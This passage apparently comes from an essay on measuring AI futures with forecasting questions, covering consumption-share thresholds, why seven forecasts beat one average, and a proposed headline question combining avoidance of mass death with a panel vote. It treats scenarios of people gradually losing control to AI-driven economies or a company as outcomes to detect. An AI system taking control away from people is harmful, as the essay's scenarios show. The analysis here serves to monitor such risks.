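The new threshold can also misclassify outcomes. A world that grew by 15% a year would fail it even if all the investment was for people's benefit, because households would consume only 23% of output. And people could lose control of their future while still consuming 35% of output. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases in which people have lost control.

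It might seem simpler to ask how much people consume, rather than what share. But if the population stays the same, average consumption after twenty years of broad prosperity is about 4.6 times today's:

0.38 × 1.10²⁰ / 0.56 ≈ 4.6

In the slow-loss future it is even higher, because 8% of an enormous economy is still a lot:

0.08 × 1.20²⁰ / 0.56 ≈ 5.5

A question about the amount would rank the slow loss of influence above broad prosperity. The share is a crude measure of influence, but it at least puts the two in the right order.

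These indicators also come from whatever statistics were available. To learn as much as possible about the end of the century from a reading in 2040, it would be better to start with expert interviews, as McCaslin and colleagues did.

### Several numbers or one?

After the revision, the best future gets five Yeses on questions 2 to 6. The company-run world, the slow loss of influence and the catastrophe get four each. An average with equal weights would give these three futures 80%, even though nobody can remove the ruler in the first, people no longer run anything in the second, and 400 million people are dead in the third. Different weights would give them different scores, but choosing those weights means deciding how many deaths are as bad as a dictatorship.

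The forecasts also have different uses. A health ministry preparing for an engineered pandemic needs the forecast for question 2, while a competition authority worried about one company needs the one for question 5. If the average fell from 80% to 75%, neither could tell whether the forecast it needs had changed. So the seven forecasts should appear separately, with the fifth-year and twentieth-year readings side by side.

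There is still a good case for a headline figure. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators but also recommended developing a few headline indicators, because a detailed dashboard isn't always the best tool for informing the public or making high-level decisions. GDP became "the number by which the world judges itself" despite decades of warnings against using it that way, and seven separate forecasts would struggle to get as much attention. If the people who run the questions don't choose a headline figure, journalists will, and they may well choose the most frightening or the most cheerful one. A government choosing between two policies must also weigh deaths against freedom somehow, and a published figure at least shows one way of doing so.

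The best candidate is probably a separate question: if advanced AI arrives by 2060, will the world avoid mass death and will at least half of the panel vote Yes? Under this question, the catastrophe future resolves No even though the panel approves of it, and high incomes can't make up for the company's rule.

Forecasters should directly estimate the chance that both conditions are met, because separate forecasts of mass death and of the panel's vote don't give that probability.
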